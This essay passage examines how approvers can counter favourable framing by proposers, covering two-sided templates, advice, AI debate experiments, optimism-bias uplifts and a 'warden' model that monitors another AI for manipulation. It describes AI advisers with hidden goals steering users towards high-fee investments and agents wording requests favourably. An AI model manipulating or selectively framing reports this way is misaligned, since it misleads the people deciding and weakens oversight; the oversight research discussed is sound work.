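> The new system gets 90% of parcels to customers on time. It can be running in six weeks, sooner than any other on the market, and its results have improved substantially since March. If we keep the current system, 12,000 parcels will arrive late next year.

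All of this is true. On a two-sided template, the same plan looks like this:

| | New system | Current system |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels on time, per 100,000 a year | 90,000 | 88,000 |
| Parcels late, per 100,000 a year | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| On-time rate before and after March | 89.5%, 90.5% | 88%, 88% |
| Source of the figures | One trial depot | All depots |
| Time until it is running | 6 weeks | Already running |
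| Cost per year | £400,000 | £150,000 |
| Who gains from approval | The manager's department, which would run it | Nobody |

The manager's summary gave a success rate for the new system and a number of failures for the old one, which hid how similar the two systems are. The template also replaces "improved substantially" with one percentage point and adds the price. If the company delivers 100,000 parcels a year, it would pay £250,000 more to have 2,000 fewer arrive late, or £125 for each late delivery avoided. The board should approve the plan if a late parcel loses the company £200 in refunds and lost custom, but reject it if the loss is £50. The summary didn't give the board enough information to work this out.

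A template with only a "success rate" box would be much less useful, because Leong's experiments suggest that wording can sway people even when nobody chose it. The comparison with the current system matters too, because the board can't judge a figure such as 90% without knowing what is normal. A template may also help AI reviewers, as a standard form for probabilities did in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

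Templates have two drawbacks. The first is that the manager can still choose what goes into them, for instance by running the trial at the easiest depot, so somebody else should choose the period and the comparison. If an AI agent writes the proposal, an ordinary program could fill in the figures from the company's records. The second drawback is that the board loses whatever it could have learned from an honest manager's choice of words.

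### Advice and discussion

A board can also leave the manager's wording as it is and get advice from someone else. In another 2001 article, *Using Credible Advice to Overcome Framing Effects*, Druckman gave people well-known framing problems along with advice from a source they considered credible. Many followed the advice instead of the frame, and the framing effects shrank sharply or disappeared.

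This satisfies the first requirement but not necessarily the second. If everyone follows the same adviser, the manager's wording will make no difference even when the adviser is wrong. The board then depends on the adviser instead of the manager, which is an improvement only if the adviser knows the subject and has no stake in the decision.

Discussing a plan may not help board members who have all read the same summary. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read one of two articles, which presented campaign finance reform as a matter of either free speech or the power of special interests. Some then discussed it in groups. Their 2003 paper reports that discussion eliminated the framing effect in groups that included people who had read different articles, but made no difference when everyone had read the same one. A chair could therefore give half of the members the manager's summary and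 the other half a critic's.

A critic needs a good case to help an approver discount favourable framing. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) presented people with competing frames on urban growth and on a rally by an extremist group. Competition changed the influence of framing but did not eliminate it, and a frame's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. Asking a reluctant colleague to play devil's advocate for two minutes may therefore do little against a well-prepared proposal.

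### Two advocates instead of one

In a debate, each advocate can also answer the other. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps a judge who knows less than the advocates. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the advocates had read. In one version, two people argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short quotations from the story. In the other, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

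Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser, although the debates were about a third shorter. About half of the errors with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, much as a manager does by leaving out the price. But debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human advocates.

Newer AI systems argue better, and people have since judged more accurately with AI debates than with single AI advisers. An early example is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans with either mainstream or sceptical views on Covid-19 judged whether claims about it were true. They were right 70.1% of the time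 after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o and 60.0% of the time after talking to one copy, which again argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

Rahman and colleagues also report how judges did when the single adviser was right and when it was wrong, which makes it possible to check both requirements. Pooling their figures gives this comparison:

| What the judge heard | Correct before | Correct after |
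|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| A debate | 63% | 70% |

Debate protected people from bad advice but also made them less likely to accept good advice. On these figures, a single adviser leads to more correct judgements than a debate if the adviser is right more than about 70% of the time. An approver whose AI system is nearly always right could therefore judge less accurately if an opponent argued against every request. Debate may still be worthwhile if approving a bad plan does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

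The most recent large test gives debate weaker support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (from 51.3% to 48.8%). But the debate group started lower, and the percentages imply only about 90 judges in that group and 80 in the other. The 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

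AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. A company that has one model judge a debate between two others can't assume the debate will make the judge more accurate.

Panels of human judges did best when they voted separately and their votes were weighted, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, people in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than people in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which fits Druckman and Nelson's finding that discussion helps when people arrive with different views.

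None of these studies compared favourable and unfavourable wordings of the same fact, so they show whether judges find the truth but not how much of a framing effect remains. An opponent who replies "it fails in 10%" only gives the board both wordings, and some of the framing effect would probably survive. An opponent should help more against emphasis frames, if they can see the same records as the manager and produce the price the manager left out.

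Debate also takes time. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is reasonable for a major investment but too long for each request from an agent that makes dozens a day. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also points out that a user typically reviews one model's answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a cooperative alternative that reduces a complicated disagreement to simpler points the judge can check. For the routing system, those points might be the price and the choice of depot.

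Debate may help approvers less as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight methods. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system, but all four methods succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

### Adding a fixed percentage

Governments have long known that sponsors of large projects underestimate costs. The UK Treasury responded by adding a standard percentage, called an optimism-bias uplift, to the sponsor's estimate. To set the percentages, the consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large public projects in 2002 and compared their early estimates with their final costs. The Treasury's guidance gave an uplift range of 3% to 44% for the capital cost of ordinary civil engineering, such as a road.

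The appraiser starts with the upper uplift of 44%, so an estimate of £100 million becomes £144 million. The sponsor can then get this uplift reduced by showing that the usual causes of overruns, such as an unclear specification, are under control. If those causes account for half of the expected overrun, the uplift falls to 22%.

In 2004, Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI developed a method for the Department for Transport that raises cost estimates according to how much risk of going over budget the approver will accept. The estimate for a road had to be raised by 15% for an even chance of staying within budget, and by 32% for an 80% chance.

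Approvers may know that an estimate is too low, but most can't tell by how much. An uplift solves this problem, and works well if sponsors are sincerely optimistic and do not react to the correction. But suppose the government will approve a road only if the adjusted cost is below £130 million. A sponsor who would have quoted £100 million can get through by quoting £90 million, which becomes £129.6 million. An honest sponsor who quotes £120 million for a road that will cost exactly that is turned down, because the adjusted figure is £172.8 million. The uplift has then rewarded exaggeration and blocked a good project. Disclosure likewise led the coin-jar advisers to exaggerate more.

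Updating the uplift from recent projects does not solve this, because a larger uplift gives sponsors a reason to quote even less. A separate uplift for each sponsor, based on its own record, is fairer to honest sponsors and discourages low quotes, because a low quote now leads to a larger uplift later. It only works for sponsors with many finished projects. An AI system that writes thousands of estimates a month could build up such a record quickly, but the company using it would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

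A fixed deduction would not remove the training pressure towards hopeful reports. If evaluators take ten points off every score, the more hopeful of two reports still scores higher.

Uplifts also apply only to forecasts. A success rate that is already accurate needs no correction, however favourably the manager words it.

### Warnings, practice and feedback

Like an uplift, a general warning counts against honest proposers too. An alternative is to warn approvers only when something looks wrong. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second AI system that reads a user's conversation with the first. The warden privately advises the user when it detects manipulation, but it can't block anything.

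Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI system's help, and half of the participants also had a warden. In two of the decisions, the AI system had a hidden goal, such as selling an investment with a high fee. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. When the AI system was honest, the warden reduced the share of participants who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the warden improves decisions overall when more than about 20% of AI advisers are manipulative.

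In a hiring decision, the warden often wrongly treated an honest discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. In the investment decision, it treated an honest interest in higher average returns as suspicious. But when a coding agent asked for access to a folder, users with a warden usually offered something narrower, such as a single file, instead of refusing. Offering narrower access is a good response when a request's risk is unclear, and an approver can do it without knowing how far to discount the agent's wording.

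The warden was a weaker model than the one it monitored, so a company may not need its best system for monitoring. However, the manipulative systems were steering people towards a bad decision. It is harder to catch a system that describes a sound plan too favourably, and a warden that flagged all favourable wording would soon be no more useful than a warning banner.

Approvers can't learn how large their own bias is from a warning, even a good one. They need to compare their judgements with what happened. Michael and colleagues had judges state how likely each answer was to be correct, gave them a score that rewarded accurate probabilities, and showed them the right answer after every session. The judges' confidence was about right overall, but too high when they felt nearly certain. The study had no group without feedback, so we can't tell how much the practice helped. Feedback on only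 two house prices made no clear difference to Cain and colleagues' estimators, so a little practice is probably not enough.

In its ordinary work, a board also rarely learns how rejected plans would have turned out, so it can discover that it was too trusting more easily than that it was too suspicious. A company that uses coding agents can provide the missing feedback by running some of the refused steps on a copy of the system and showing users which would have been harmless.

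Such a company can also measure the framing effect in its own staff. It could randomly assign similar steps to be described in the agent's usual words or in blunter ones, and compare how often staff accept each version. If they accepted 70% of the steps in the agent's words and 50% in the blunter ones, 400 decisions under each wording would be enough to estimate the 20-point difference to within about 7 points. A board that makes thirty decisions a year would have too few cases for this, and would do better to require the template.
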